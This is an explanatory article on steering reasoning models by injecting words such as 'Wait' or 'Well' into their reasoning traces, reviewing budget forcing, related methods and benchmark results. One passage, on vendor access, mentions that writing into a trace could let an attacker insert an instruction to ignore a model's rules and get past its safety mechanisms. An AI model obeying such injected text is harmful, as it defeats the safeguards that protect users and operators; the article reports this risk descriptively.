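# Steering a language model's reasoning by injecting phrases such as "Wait"

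## How phrase injection works and what access it needs

Phrase injection steers a language model while it writes. The person running the model, or a program acting for them, inserts chosen words into the text the model is generating, and the model continues as if it had written them. Researchers use it mostly on reasoning models, which are trained to write out their thinking before giving an answer. Inserting "Wait" in the middle of that thinking often makes the model go back over its work. A hint to be brief can shorten what follows, and an instruction can change which requirements of the task the model attends to. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed, so the literature calls the model frozen.

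### How a model writes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one, often by a weighted random draw. The software appends that token and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this for each token in the answer.

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) writes one round of generation as `y_j = LM([x, y_<j])`, where `x` is the prompt, `y_<j` is everything generated so far, and the brackets concatenate them. The model's input is therefore a single string of tokens, with no record of which ones the model produced and which ones an operator inserted. Every token generated after an injected phrase depends on a text that includes it, so the phrase influences later tokens by the same route as the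 model's own words.

A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, the text of its thinking. A special token, the end-of-thinking marker, closes the trace, and the model then writes its answer from the question and the whole trace. Apart from the markers at either end, the trace is ordinary text of the same kind as the answer, and the model has learned to put its scratch work there, as Ronacher (2026) explains in *What Is Reasoning*. According to Marie (2026) in *Reasoning Budgets vs. Structured CoT*, a trace may contain plans, calculations, checks, failed attempts and corrections. Traces from Google's Gemma 4 often stay below 20,000 tokens, while some Qwen models from Alibaba can pass 100,000 before they answer. Marie also warns that a trace is not guaranteed to be a faithful account of the computation inside the model. Injection can work without that guarantee because it only requires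 later tokens to depend on earlier ones.

One difference between the model's own words and inserted ones is that the model gave its own words a reasonable probability before the software picked them, and may have given the inserted ones hardly any. Marie raises a related worry that when software cuts traces short or forces them into a fixed structure, the model is left with a kind of trace it never saw in training and may lose the behaviour that made thinking useful. An injected phrase can also produce a trace unlike those in training.

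### The injection loop

Nearly every method of phrase injection is a variation on one loop. The event that sets off an injection is its trigger.

```
text = question + marker that opens the trace
used = 0

repeat:
    candidate = next token the model picks after reading text
    if trigger(text, candidate) and used < limit:
        text = text + phrase        # candidate is thrown away
        used = used + 1
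    else:
        text = text + candidate
    if text ends with the end-of-thinking marker:
        leave the loop

generate the answer from text
```

Suppose a model multiplying 17 by 24 writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 58, and that the total is 398, then generates the end-of-thinking marker. If the trigger is an attempt to stop, the loop discards the marker and adds "Wait". Text after "Wait" seldom goes straight to a final answer, so the model is now likely, though not certain, to recheck the calculation. It may correct 17 × 4 to 68 and the total to 408, or it may repeat the mistake. On another problem, it may abandon a correct answer.

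The same loop can end a trace early. When the trace reaches a set number of tokens, the loop injects a phrase that ends with the end-of-thinking marker, and the model moves on to its answer.

An operator can inject a phrase without handling tokens one by one. Many of the programs that run a model and answer requests to it, known as serving software, accept a stop string and halt generation when that string appears. The operator requests text up to the next paragraph break, adds the phrase to the end, and submits the result as the start of a new request. The model processes the few added words quickly, so most of the extra computation comes from whatever it goes on to write because of them.

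Four choices separate one method from another: when to inject, where in the trace, which words, and how often.

A trigger determines when to inject the phrase. It can be a plain string, such as a reflection word like "Hmm" that the model has just produced. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, start from paragraph breaks, which they treat as the boundaries between reasoning steps. Breaks alone were a crude guide, since one step may run over several paragraphs and neighbouring steps may be closely connected. So they also use the entropy of the first token after the break as a sign of the model's uncertainty. Entropy measures how evenly the model's probability is spread over the possible next tokens.

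The trigger doesn't determine the phrase's position, because the same trigger can fire near the start of a trace or twenty thousand tokens into it. At the start there is no earlier reasoning, but near the end everything the model has already worked out also influences what it writes next and may outweigh the phrase.

The choice of phrase depends on the kind of step the operator wants next. Yang and colleagues sort reasoning steps into six types and note the words that tend to come with them, such as "Next" with a step forward, "Alternatively" with a new approach and "Wait" with a check. The phrase can also be a full-sentence instruction. The loop above needs its limit because a rule that blocked every attempt to stop would never let the model answer.

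### Neighbouring methods

Three other ways of steering a model are easy to confuse with phrase injection. The first is prompting. A prompt also conditions the later tokens, but it is written before generation begins, so nobody can adapt it to what the model writes. The "effort" settings in many products can work this way. Ronacher shows that gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, receives its setting as a line in the system prompt that reads "Reasoning: low".

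Activation steering changes the intermediate values a model computes as it reads, usually by adding a fixed set of numbers to them, so it inserts no words into the trace. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights and affects every later use. An injected phrase affects only one response, and anyone reading the trace can see exactly what was added and where.

### From "Let's think step by step" to "Wait"

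Researchers knew that a few words could set off reasoning before reasoning models existed. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues began models' answers with "Let's think step by step", and the models they tested solved many more arithmetic word problems than when they answered directly. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained to reason at length. Its users paid for that reasoning but could not read it, as Willison noted in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, followed within months, with Alibaba's QwQ preview in November 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Users could read the reasoning traces of both. In *s1*, also from January, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) blocked the end-of-thinking marker whenever their model tried to stop too soon and appended "Wait" instead. This was one half of a method they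 named budget forcing, and much of the later work starts from it.

### Who can write into a trace

Who can use the technique still depends on the difference between o1 and R1. An operator needs either raw text completion or control of decoding. Raw text completion means being able to submit a question with an unfinished trace and have the model continue from the last word. Decoding is the stage at which software turns the model's probabilities into a chosen token. Some interventions require more access than others.

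| Intervention | Access it takes |
|---|---|
| A fixed phrase at the start of the trace | Permission to write the trace's opening words |
| A phrase after a paragraph break or a given word | A readable trace, a way to halt there, and a way to resume from edited text |
| "Wait" in place of the end-of-thinking marker | The same, halting at the marker, or a decoding rule that blocks it |
| A phrase when entropy rises | The model's token probabilities |
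| A choice between continuations by a score from the model's inner layers | The values those layers compute |

Anyone with the weights on their own machine can do everything in the table with some programming. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, already supports part of it. Its guide to reasoning models, *Reasoning Outputs*, describes a thinking budget for models such as Qwen3, DeepSeek and Nemotron3. The server counts tokens from the opening marker and forces a closing string at the limit. That string can include a phrase before the closing marker, such as the guide's example, "I have to give the solution based on the reasoning directly now." On a shared server, each user sets the budget for a request, but whoever starts the server sets the wording.

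llama.cpp, another open-source program for running models, long refused to continue a reply that someone else had begun if the model was a reasoning model. A change of May 2026, listed in its release notes as *server, webui*, removed that refusal, so a user can stop a trace partway and resume it. The change covers models that mark their thinking with a simple opening and closing pair. It leaves out gpt-oss, which sorts its output into named channels. A follow-up commit, llama.cpp's *server, webui*, adopted the request flag that vLLM and the Transformers library already used for continuing an unfinished message. llama.cpp also has an option that inserts a message when a reasoning budget runs out. llama.cpp's *Feature Request* (2026), which a user opened in March, asks for a gentler ending than this hard cutoff, which can fall in the middle of a sentence.

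Developers can inject phrases into gpt-oss's reasoning by building the raw text by hand. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains which channel carries the reasoning and when to drop it from later turns. It also notes that OpenAI's hosted models do not provide the raw reasoning.

As of late 2026, developers cannot write into the reasoning trace of models hosted by OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens and gives developers only encrypted reasoning items to pass back in later requests. Developers can set the effort, choose a standard or "pro" mode, and cap the number of tokens. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, with an optional summary of the reasoning and an encrypted signature. Developers who keep the conversation history themselves must send back each block of thought unchanged.

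Anthropic has explicitly closed the most routes. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers never receive the raw reasoning, only a summary written by a different model or an empty field. If a developer puts text into that empty field and sends it back, the interface ignores it. Claude 4.6 and later models also reject prefilling, which means supplying the first words of the model's reply, and earlier models reject it while thinking is on. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the newest models also tie each block of thinking to the conversation before it, so a request that alters an earlier message can fail with an error.

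The token caps on these services can't replace a forced close. When a response from OpenAI or Google reaches its cap during the reasoning, generation ends, and the user may pay for the thinking without receiving an answer. vLLM's budget instead closes the trace and lets the model go on to answer. Ronacher mentions a 2026 paper that showed how to extract hidden traces from closed models, but reading a trace afterward doesn't let anyone change it while the model is writing it.

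DeepSeek is the exception among the commercial services. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* lists a beta field that takes reasoning text as input for the model's last message. According to DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, a developer uses it by sending the request to a separate beta address, making the final message one from the assistant, and flagging that message as a prefix. The model then continues from there. A developer can use this to inject a phrase at the start of a trace, or at a later point by sending back a longer piece of the trace with the phrase at its end.

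*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* found in 2025 that most closed services did not support such edits, and warned that a public interface for them could help attackers get past a model's safety mechanisms. The same access that lets a user insert a reminder to be careful would also let an attacker insert an instruction to ignore the model's rules. Because of the restriction, outside researchers have to run their experiments on open-weight models, and only the companies can directly check whether the results carry over to the closed models most people use.

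## Making a model think longer when it tries to stop

The simplest way to use write access to a reasoning trace is to keep the model from ending it. As in the multiplication example, a model made to continue after "Wait" may correct a mistake, repeat it, or abandon a correct answer. Researchers have been measuring how often each happens since early 2025, and the later results are much less favourable than the first.

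### Budget forcing

Budget forcing sets a maximum or a minimum on the length of a trace. To enforce a maximum, the software appends the end-of-thinking marker when the trace reaches the limit, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model gives the best answer it has reached so far. To enforce a minimum, the software replaces the marker with "Wait" each time the model tries to stop, up to a set number of times, and then leaves the marker in place.

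Muennighoff and colleagues illustrate this by asking their model, s1-32B, how many r's are in "raspberry". The model went through the word letter by letter but left out one of the two r's near the end, so it counted 2 and tried to stop. The software blocked the marker and appended "Wait". The model then went back to the question, spelled the word out again with all three r's, and answered 3.

The researchers fine-tuned the model before these experiments and did not change its weights during them. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open-weight chat model from Alibaba, and trained it on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning traces and answers from a Google Gemini model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The researchers graded only about 54% of the answers as correct, but accepted the errors because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

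This preparation accounts for most of the improvement. On AIME24, 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students, the original Qwen model scored 26.7% and the fine-tuned one 50.0%. Budget forcing then raised the score to 56.7%, or from 15 problems to 17. It also raised the score from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, and from 92.6% to 93.0% on the 500 competition problems of MATH500. The small gain on MATH500 seems to come from capping the model's thinking, since a cap of about 30,000 tokens already gave 93.0% and adding "Wait" twice didn't change the score. The cap helped because it ended endless loops and made the model guess.

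The researchers blocked the marker two, four and six times, and by six the AIME24 curve had flattened. Blocking it too often could make the model repeat itself in a loop instead of reasoning further. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, also limits the method, because every continuation makes the trace longer.

Muennighoff and colleagues also argued that extending one trace works better than sampling many answers and taking the most common one. They found that majority voting over as many as 64 answers from the original Qwen model could not match s1-32B. But only s1-32B had the additional fine-tuning, so we can't tell from this comparison which method uses tokens better. Later researchers compared the two methods on the same model.

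### Adaptive Injection Decoding

A similar interruption can help a model that hardly reasons at all. *Well, Keep Thinking* (Jin, Yeom and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. These small models have no separate reasoning trace, so the sign that they are about to stop is the end-of-text token, which ends the whole response.

The researchers first examined Llama's incorrect responses on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In 58.05% of these responses, the model stopped at once without writing anything, a failure the researchers call silence. Another 31.7% contained text but no reasoning, such as the question repeated, a run of numbers or web-page code. In 5.45%, the model began to reason but then broke off or strayed from the problem.

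Their method, Adaptive Injection Decoding, watches for the end-of-text token and intervenes once:

```
injected = False

repeat up to the maximum length:
    p = probabilities of the next token, given text
    if not injected and end-of-text is among the k most probable tokens:
        text = text + "Well"
        injected = True
    else:
        token = most probable token in p
        if token is end-of-text: stop
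        text = text + token
```

This trigger is more sensitive than the one in budget forcing. It fires whenever the end-of-text token is among the model's `k` most likely next tokens, even if the model was about to write something else. The researchers set `k` to 2 for Llama and Gemma and to 5 for Mistral. Gemma and Mistral ranked the end-of-text token highly from early in their responses, so the injection could come well before they would have stopped.

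"Well" did best among the phrases the researchers tried, and they used it throughout. They ran each model with and without "Let's think step by step" added to the question. The table gives the accuracy on GSM8K and on MultiArith, a set of easier arithmetic problems.

| Model and test | Question alone | With "Well" | With step-by-step prompt | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiArith | 15.56% | 50.56% | 77.22% | 78.33% |
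| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 6.97% | 34.57% | 48.90% | 34.34% |
| Gemma-7B, MultiArith | 10.00% | 15.00% | 46.11% | 73.33% |
| Gemma-7B, GSM8K | 48.98% | 45.26% | 38.59% | 44.81% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, MultiArith | 16.11% | 27.78% | 29.44% | 37.22% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, GSM8K | 7.73% | 15.31% | 17.21% | 15.39% |

With and without the prompt, the injection raised all three models' average scores across five tests, which included commonsense and logic questions. Llama's average rose from 22.66% to 36.90% without the prompt and from 39.85% to 43.35% with it.

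The individual results are more mixed. For Llama, the prompt alone did much better on both arithmetic tests than "Well" alone, so the injection gave only part of the improvement that a short instruction would have given. Using both lowered Llama's GSM8K score by more than 14 points compared with the prompt alone. A likely reason is that the trigger fires whether the model is stopping too early or at the right point. Once the prompt has led the model to write a full solution, the end-of-text token rises into the top two because the work is done, and injecting "Well" makes the model continue past a correct answer.

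The large gains therefore come mostly from getting a model that writes almost nothing to attempt the problem, and they are poor evidence about budget forcing. A reasoning model has already attempted the problem when it tries to stop, so "Wait" has to make it find a fault in that attempt.

### Repeating "Wait" on other reasoning models

The s1 experiment used one model and at most six continuations. Later tests went much further, mostly using the R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on the output of its large reasoning model R1. Their names include their size in billions of parameters.

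In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (February 2025), Zeng, Cheng and colleagues forced models to continue reasoning 40 times in a row on 90 AIME problems. They removed the final answer from each solution and appended "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model assigned the higher probability. The accuracy of R1-Distill-1.5B and Alibaba's QwQ fell steadily with more continuations. R1-Distill-14B, R1-Distill-32B and LIMO, another model fine-tuned on a small set of traces, improved at first and then fluctuated without improving further. Most of their early improvement came from solutions that were initially short.

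Accuracy also rose and then fell on easier problems. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeatedly added "Wait" to the reasoning of three R1-Distill models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the smallest model scored 82.2% when it stopped by itself, after an average of 385 thinking tokens. With a few continuations it reached 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens, but by 15,980 tokens it had dropped to 70.3%. All three models showed the same rise and fall, on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 as well.

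How soon accuracy starts to fall is less settled. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran budget forcing on the 1.5B and 7B models with limits from two continuations to a hundred, and then with no limit except the token budget. Average accuracy across five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge peaked at two continuations for both models. At that point it was about 7% higher than with ordinary generation for the smaller model and 9% higher for the larger. These are relative gains, so a 7% gain would raise a score of 50% to 53.5%.

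*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports worse results for the same two models and for R1-Distill-14B. Its software cut each response at the first sign of a final answer, added "Wait", and had the model continue, repeating this until the budget ran out or it had added "Wait" 20 times. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary generation in almost every comparison. The test averaged 128 samples, while Metel and colleagues generated one response per question, so its scores depend less on chance. It also forced far more than two continuations, which probably explains much of the difference in results. The smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell as the number of forced continuations rose.

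Using a larger model does not guarantee a better result. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that budget forcing barely changed the performance of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and could make a 70-billion-parameter one perform worse.

Newer models have done better in at least one test. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) inserted "Wait" whenever a trace fell short of a minimum length. On AIME24, Qwen3-8B rose from 46.67% with a minimum of 2,000 tokens to 73.33% with 20,000, then fell to 66.67% with 24,000. Along the way, its score dropped from 63.33% at 6,000 tokens to 53.33% at 10,000, a difference of three of the set's 30 problems. R1-Distill-Llama-8B peaked at 53.33% with 10,000 tokens and was back at 40.00% by 24,000.

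Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul applied budget forcing to several model families, including models without reasoning training, in *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?* (ICLR 2026). They too report that it helps only in some cases.

### What the models do after "Wait"

An accuracy curve shows only the balance of gains and losses, not how individual answers change. When those answers are examined, the most common outcome is that the answer stays the same.

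In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) tested s1 with up to seven "Wait"s and four other models with two, all on AIME 2024. For those four, Wu appended "Wait" to the finished response and sent the whole conversation back to the model. The table shows averages over repeated runs.

| Model | Accuracy at first | After one "Wait" | After two | Answer unchanged by the second | Second re-check identical to the first, word for word |
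|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30% | 30% | 98.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 87.8% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 82% | 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 55.6% |

DeepSeek-V3 often began with a phrase like "Let's re-check this" and then copied the solution it had already given. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gained nothing, even though it is the most similar of the four models to those budget forcing is meant for.

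Muennighoff and colleagues had suggested reducing repetition with a higher sampling temperature, which makes the model pick improbable tokens more often, or a frequency penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that the text already contains. Wu tried both. At a temperature of about 2, DeepSeek-V3's word-for-word copies almost disappeared, but its initial accuracy fell to 20%, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved no problems on its first attempt. The frequency penalty did little because the models were repeating whole solutions, not single sentences.

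When answers did change, they didn't reliably improve. With one "Wait", s1 solved the first of two particular problems and missed the second. A second "Wait" reversed those results, and the total number of problems solved stayed the same. That total rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth. In a simpler example from Wu, a model asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger chose 9.11, corrected itself to 9.8 after one "Wait", and went back to 9.11 after another.

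Zeng and colleagues counted how often answers changed between right and wrong over their 40 continuations. Corrections of a wrong answer stayed below 10% for every model. QwQ and R1-Distill-1.5B changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, which explains why their accuracy fell. R1-Distill-14B and R1-Distill-32B corrected more answers than they made wrong, but when their first answer was wrong they kept it about 70% of the time, and the corrections levelled off after roughly ten continuations.

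Wu also disputes what the rising curve in the s1 paper means. Much of that curve comes from the other half of budget forcing, where the software cuts traces short. If a model needs 3,000 tokens for a problem and has to answer after 1,000, it will often be wrong, so accuracy rises as the cap is relaxed. Wu found this pattern in every model for which a cap could be enforced, whether or not it had been trained on long reasoning traces. The pattern shows that cutting a model off lowers its accuracy, but not that the model benefits from going past its own stopping point. The s1 evidence for that benefit is a gain of two AIME problems and a few on GPQA.

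### Does the extra thinking correct errors?

Ghosal and colleagues go further and call the early gains an illusion. On their account, "Wait" makes the model's answers more varied, and more varied answers can hit the right one more often even if the model reasons no better. They illustrate this with a simple model in which answers are points on a line. The model's answers have centre `μ_π` and variance `σ_π²`, and the reward for an answer is a bell curve with centre `μ_r` and variance `σ_r²`. The average reward is then

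`E[r] = 1/√(2πS) · exp(−(μ_r − μ_π)² / 2S)`, where `S = σ_r² + σ_π²`.

If the answers cluster tightly in the wrong place, spreading them out brings some closer to the right place, so the exponential term grows and the average reward rises. If they spread too far, most land far from the right place, so the fraction in front shrinks and the average reward falls. The average reward peaks when `S` equals the squared distance between the two centres. If the answers already cluster close to the right place, any extra spread lowers the reward.

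To test the idea, the researchers sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, meaning how evenly they were spread over different possibilities. For R1-Distill-1.5B on GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, accuracy started at 83.2% and rose by 1.5 points as entropy went from 0.02 to 0.12, then fell to 78.3% as entropy reached 3.0.

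These figures are strong evidence that long forced traces make a model's answers more varied, but weaker evidence that the early gains are illusory. A model that fixes a mistake on only some attempts will also give more varied answers than one that always makes it, so we would expect entropy to rise whether the gains are real or illusory. Mathematical answers also don't lie on a line where a near miss earns partial credit. A fairer test would raise the temperature until the answers were as varied as they are after one "Wait", and then compare the accuracy.

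Whether making a model continue improves its accuracy depends on the share `a` of problems it had right beforehand, the chance `c` that continuing repairs a wrong answer, and the chance `h` that continuing spoils a right one. Accuracy afterwards is `a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c`, so continuing helps only if `(1 − a)c` is larger than `ah`. A model that is right 80% of the time has four right answers to spoil for every wrong one to repair, so `c` must be more than four times `h`. If the model is right 30% of the time, a `c` of about half of `h` is enough.

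If the two rates stayed the same from one continuation to the next, accuracy would move steadily toward `c/(c + h)` and settle there, never rising and then falling. In the curves from Ghosal and colleagues, accuracy does rise and then fall, so the rates must get worse as the trace grows. Even on the same problem, the tenth "Wait" is less likely than the first to help rather than hurt.

Some good evidence also supports longer reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues never proposed forty continuations, and they reported the flattening and the loops themselves. Many of the worst declines come from small models or from extreme lengths, such as 16,000 tokens on a grade-school problem. *The Sequential Edge* compared chains of reasoning that build on earlier attempts with independent chains whose answers go to a vote, using the same number of tokens for each method. Across five open models and three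 benchmarks, the chains that built on earlier attempts did better in 95.6% of configurations.

That result conflicts with critics' findings from a similar comparison. Ghosal and colleagues tested R1-Distill-1.5B on GSM8K with a budget of 16,000 tokens. Compared with ordinary generation, repeating "Wait" lowered its score by 11.8 points, while voting over several shorter traces raised it by 10.1. Zeng and colleagues also found that sampling several solutions to a problem was more likely to produce a correct one than using the same number of tokens to revise a single solution. The two sides may be testing different things, since asking a model to improve a complete earlier attempt gives it more direction than blocking its stop and adding one word. *The Sequential Edge* supports revision in general, but it doesn't show that repeating "Wait" helps.

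The benefit of making a model think longer also depends on how it was trained. In *SkillFactory* (2025), models learned to mark each new attempt with a tag. When such a model had used 4,096 tokens, the software added the tag and let it continue to 8,192. Its accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number from a set of given numbers, rose from 17.5% to 22.8%. A model trained on R1's traces gained 4.7 points from a comparable cue, and one trained only by reinforcement learning gained 1.2. Part of the improvement came from breaking loops, and some may have come from the larger budget. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning under a fixed token budget makes a model more accurate within that budget but reduces how much it benefits from thinking beyond it.

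### Keeping the trace from piling up

The tenth "Wait" may do worse than the first because of the text that has accumulated in between. If so, removing some of that text should help. Metel and colleagues tested a method based on this idea, Min-Seek, against budget forcing.

A model stores the intermediate values it has computed for earlier tokens in a key-value cache and uses them to generate each new token. Budget forcing keeps the whole trace in this cache, while Min-Seek keeps only the question, the model's first round of thinking, and the shortest later round so far. After each "Wait", the model writes a new round, which replaces the stored later round only if it is shorter. The software also renumbers the positions of the remaining tokens to close the gaps, which keeps the question from getting farther from the new tokens as the output grows.

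The preference for short rounds is based on a finding by several groups that correct solutions tend to be shorter. Zeng and colleagues, for example, compared right and wrong solutions to the same problems and found that the right ones were shorter on average for every model and dataset they tried. A model that has made a mistake tends to write a lot while trying to recover. Keeping the shortest round therefore helps avoid building on confused reasoning, without needing another model to judge which round was best.

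With Min-Seek and a limit of six or more continuations, the 1.5B model stayed between 7.6% and 14.8% above ordinary generation in relative terms, settling at 13.7% once the limit reached 100. The 7B model settled at more than 9.5% above. Budget forcing had peaked at 6.9% for the 1.5B model and 9.0% for the 7B model, and it took 29.4% and 44.0% longer than Min-Seek, respectively. Some responses may have received fewer than 100 continuations even at that limit, because the software also stopped adding them once a response had passed 32,768 tokens.

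These results come from two small models and one response per question, so the exact margins should be treated with caution. But they suggest that much of the damage from repeated "Wait" comes from the earlier reasoning that builds up in the model's key-value cache. An extra round of thinking does less harm when the model no longer has to read all the previous ones. To achieve this, an operator has to edit the cache, which requires deeper access to the model than inserting words does, and ordinary serving software doesn't offer it as a setting.

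### When to force a continuation

One or two continuations are worth trying on problems that a model often gets wrong, especially when its trace was unusually short. There is little reason to continue on easy problems, where most of the answers that could change are already right. If the budget covers several complete traces, a vote among them is also worth comparing. Iacobacci and colleagues scored 80.00% on AIME24 with Qwen3-8B by dividing 24,000 thinking tokens equally among four calls, using three for separate attempts and the last to combine their answers. One long trace with the same total budget scored 66.67%.

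The method is most useful when something outside the model can check an answer, such as a set of tests for a program. The operator can then run the check after every continuation and stop as soon as an answer passes. Without such a check, as Wu points out, the operator doesn't know when to stop adding "Wait".

Loops are the easiest failure to spot because the same passage keeps repeating. A model stuck in a loop may never produce the end-of-thinking marker, and then a trigger that waits for that marker never fires. Only a token limit will end such a trace, so anyone who sets a minimum length should also set a maximum.

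Oscillation between answers is harder to notice because each new answer comes with a plausible argument. The operator can detect it by copying the trace after each continuation, ending the reasoning in the copy, and recording the model's answer. If the answers go back and forth, the final one depends mainly on how many continuations the operator forced, and it deserves no more trust than the one before it.

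Restatement can look like careful checking. The new text may begin with a statement that the model will go over the problem again, then follow the old solution line by line. An exact comparison with the earlier text catches only the most obvious cases, so it helps to read a sample of continuations to see whether the model recalculates anything or tries another method. If it doesn't, adding more "Wait"s will mostly increase the cost of running the model.

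## Choosing the words to inject

If a model responds to "Wait" by copying its old solution, the operator can try a different word instead of adding more "Wait"s. Several groups have kept the model and the trigger the same and changed only the injected text. They found little difference between some words, but a word that works well in one model can have no effect in another.

### "Wait" and its rivals in reasoning models

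Muennighoff and colleagues stopped s1-32B from ending its trace twice per question and varied what they appended each time.

| What the software did | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model stop | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Blocked the marker, added nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Added "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Added "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
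| Added "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that "Wait" generally works best, but it beat "Hmm" by only one AIME problem. The second row shows a clearer difference. When the marker was blocked and no word was added, the model solved 14 fewer problems on MATH500 and five fewer on GPQA than when it was allowed to stop. This is probably because the model had finished and, without a new word to start from, continued its closing remarks.

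Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, compared the same three words more reliably. They used three R1-Distill models and generated 6 to 64 responses per question, depending on the test. They also tried a full sentence, "Critique your previous step and try again". The table shows accuracy on a corrected version of GSM8K with up to three forced continuations, and all standard errors are below 0.7 points.

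| Model | No continuation | "Alternatively" | "Hmm" | "Wait" | Critique sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 78.1% | 78.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 76.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.8% | 89.3% | 91.2% | 91.7% | 88.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 78.4% | 79.8% | 85.2% | 84.9% | 77.8% |

"Wait" and "Hmm" again perform almost equally, and "Alternatively" adds little. The critique sentence did not help on this test, although it is an explicit instruction to do what "Wait" is supposed to prompt. Models mostly write their traces in the first person, so a command in the middle of one is probably unfamiliar text.

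### Is "Well" a neutral word?

Jin and colleagues tested about thirty phrases with Adaptive Injection Decoding, on Llama-3.1-8B and the arithmetic problems of MultiArith. The table shows a selection.

| Injected text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Well" | 50.56% |
| "So" | 49.44% |
| "Because" | 49.44% |
| "Step" | 44.44% |
| "Let" | 38.33% |
| "Therefore" | 33.33% |
| "I might be wrong." | 33.33% |
| "Wait" | 21.11% |
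| "But" | 17.78% |
| "And" | 16.11% |
| Nothing | 15.56% |
| A line break | 14.44% |
| "Keep reasoning." | 12.22% |

Jin and colleagues suggest that "Well" does best because it is neutral, encouraging the model to continue without pushing the reasoning in any direction, but their own results count against this. "Because" has to be followed by a reason and "So" by an inference, yet both scored within 1.12 points of "Well". The scores appear to come from a set of 180 questions, so a gap of that size would be two questions. A line break, which is about as neutral as text can be, did slightly worse than no injection.

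The researchers' detailed analysis suggests a better explanation, which is that a word's effect depends on the kind of text that usually follows it. They group "Well", "So" and "Because" as words that lead toward a conclusion. On a question about Halloween candy, the model at first wrote nothing. After "Because", it explained what the problem was asking, added the two amounts, subtracted what the children had eaten and got the right answer. After "And", on another question, it made up a second question about tables that seat six. After "But", it went from a correct answer to an endless series of altered versions of the problem. After "I can do it.", it added, "I just don't know how to explain it."

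This account also fits the poor result for "Keep reasoning." After a sentence like that, the model tended to end its response or repeat the sentence. A complete sentence leaves the model nothing to finish, whereas "Because" is ungrammatical until the model supplies a reason. This can't be the full explanation, though, because "I might be wrong." is also a complete sentence and it doubled the baseline.

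### Why the best word differs between models

"Wait" was the best or nearly the best word for the reasoning models, but it improved Llama-3.1-8B's score by less than six points. Part of the difference is that a reasoning model has already written a full solution that "Wait" can refer to, while Llama had often written nothing.

The choice also depends on the model's training. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "However" in fine-tuning datasets. The median example contained none in each of five ordinary datasets, 30 in one collection of reasoning traces and 170 in another.

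Even reasoning models differ in how often they write "wait". *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured this and traced where models picked up the word. Of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces from a base model that did not use the word, 13 adopted it, typically writing it three or four times per thousand tokens. The other, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, wrote "wait" only 0.2 times per thousand tokens, but wrote "but" 98 times and "perhaps" 28 times. Reinforcement learning alone hardly ever produced the word. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained that way, solved 91.4% of MATH-500 while writing "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. A strong reasoning model may therefore have no habit of rechecking its work after "Wait".

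A word that is rare in fine-tuning data can still work, however. Tsui planted errors in the responses of 14 models without reasoning training, for example the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, and compared how often the models recovered with how often they did so when the same error stood in the user's message. He defined the blind spot as

`1 − P(correct answer | error in the model's response) / P(correct answer | same error in the user's message)`.

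The models' blind spot for errors in their own text averaged 64.5%, so they usually had the knowledge to fix the error but didn't use it. Appending "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

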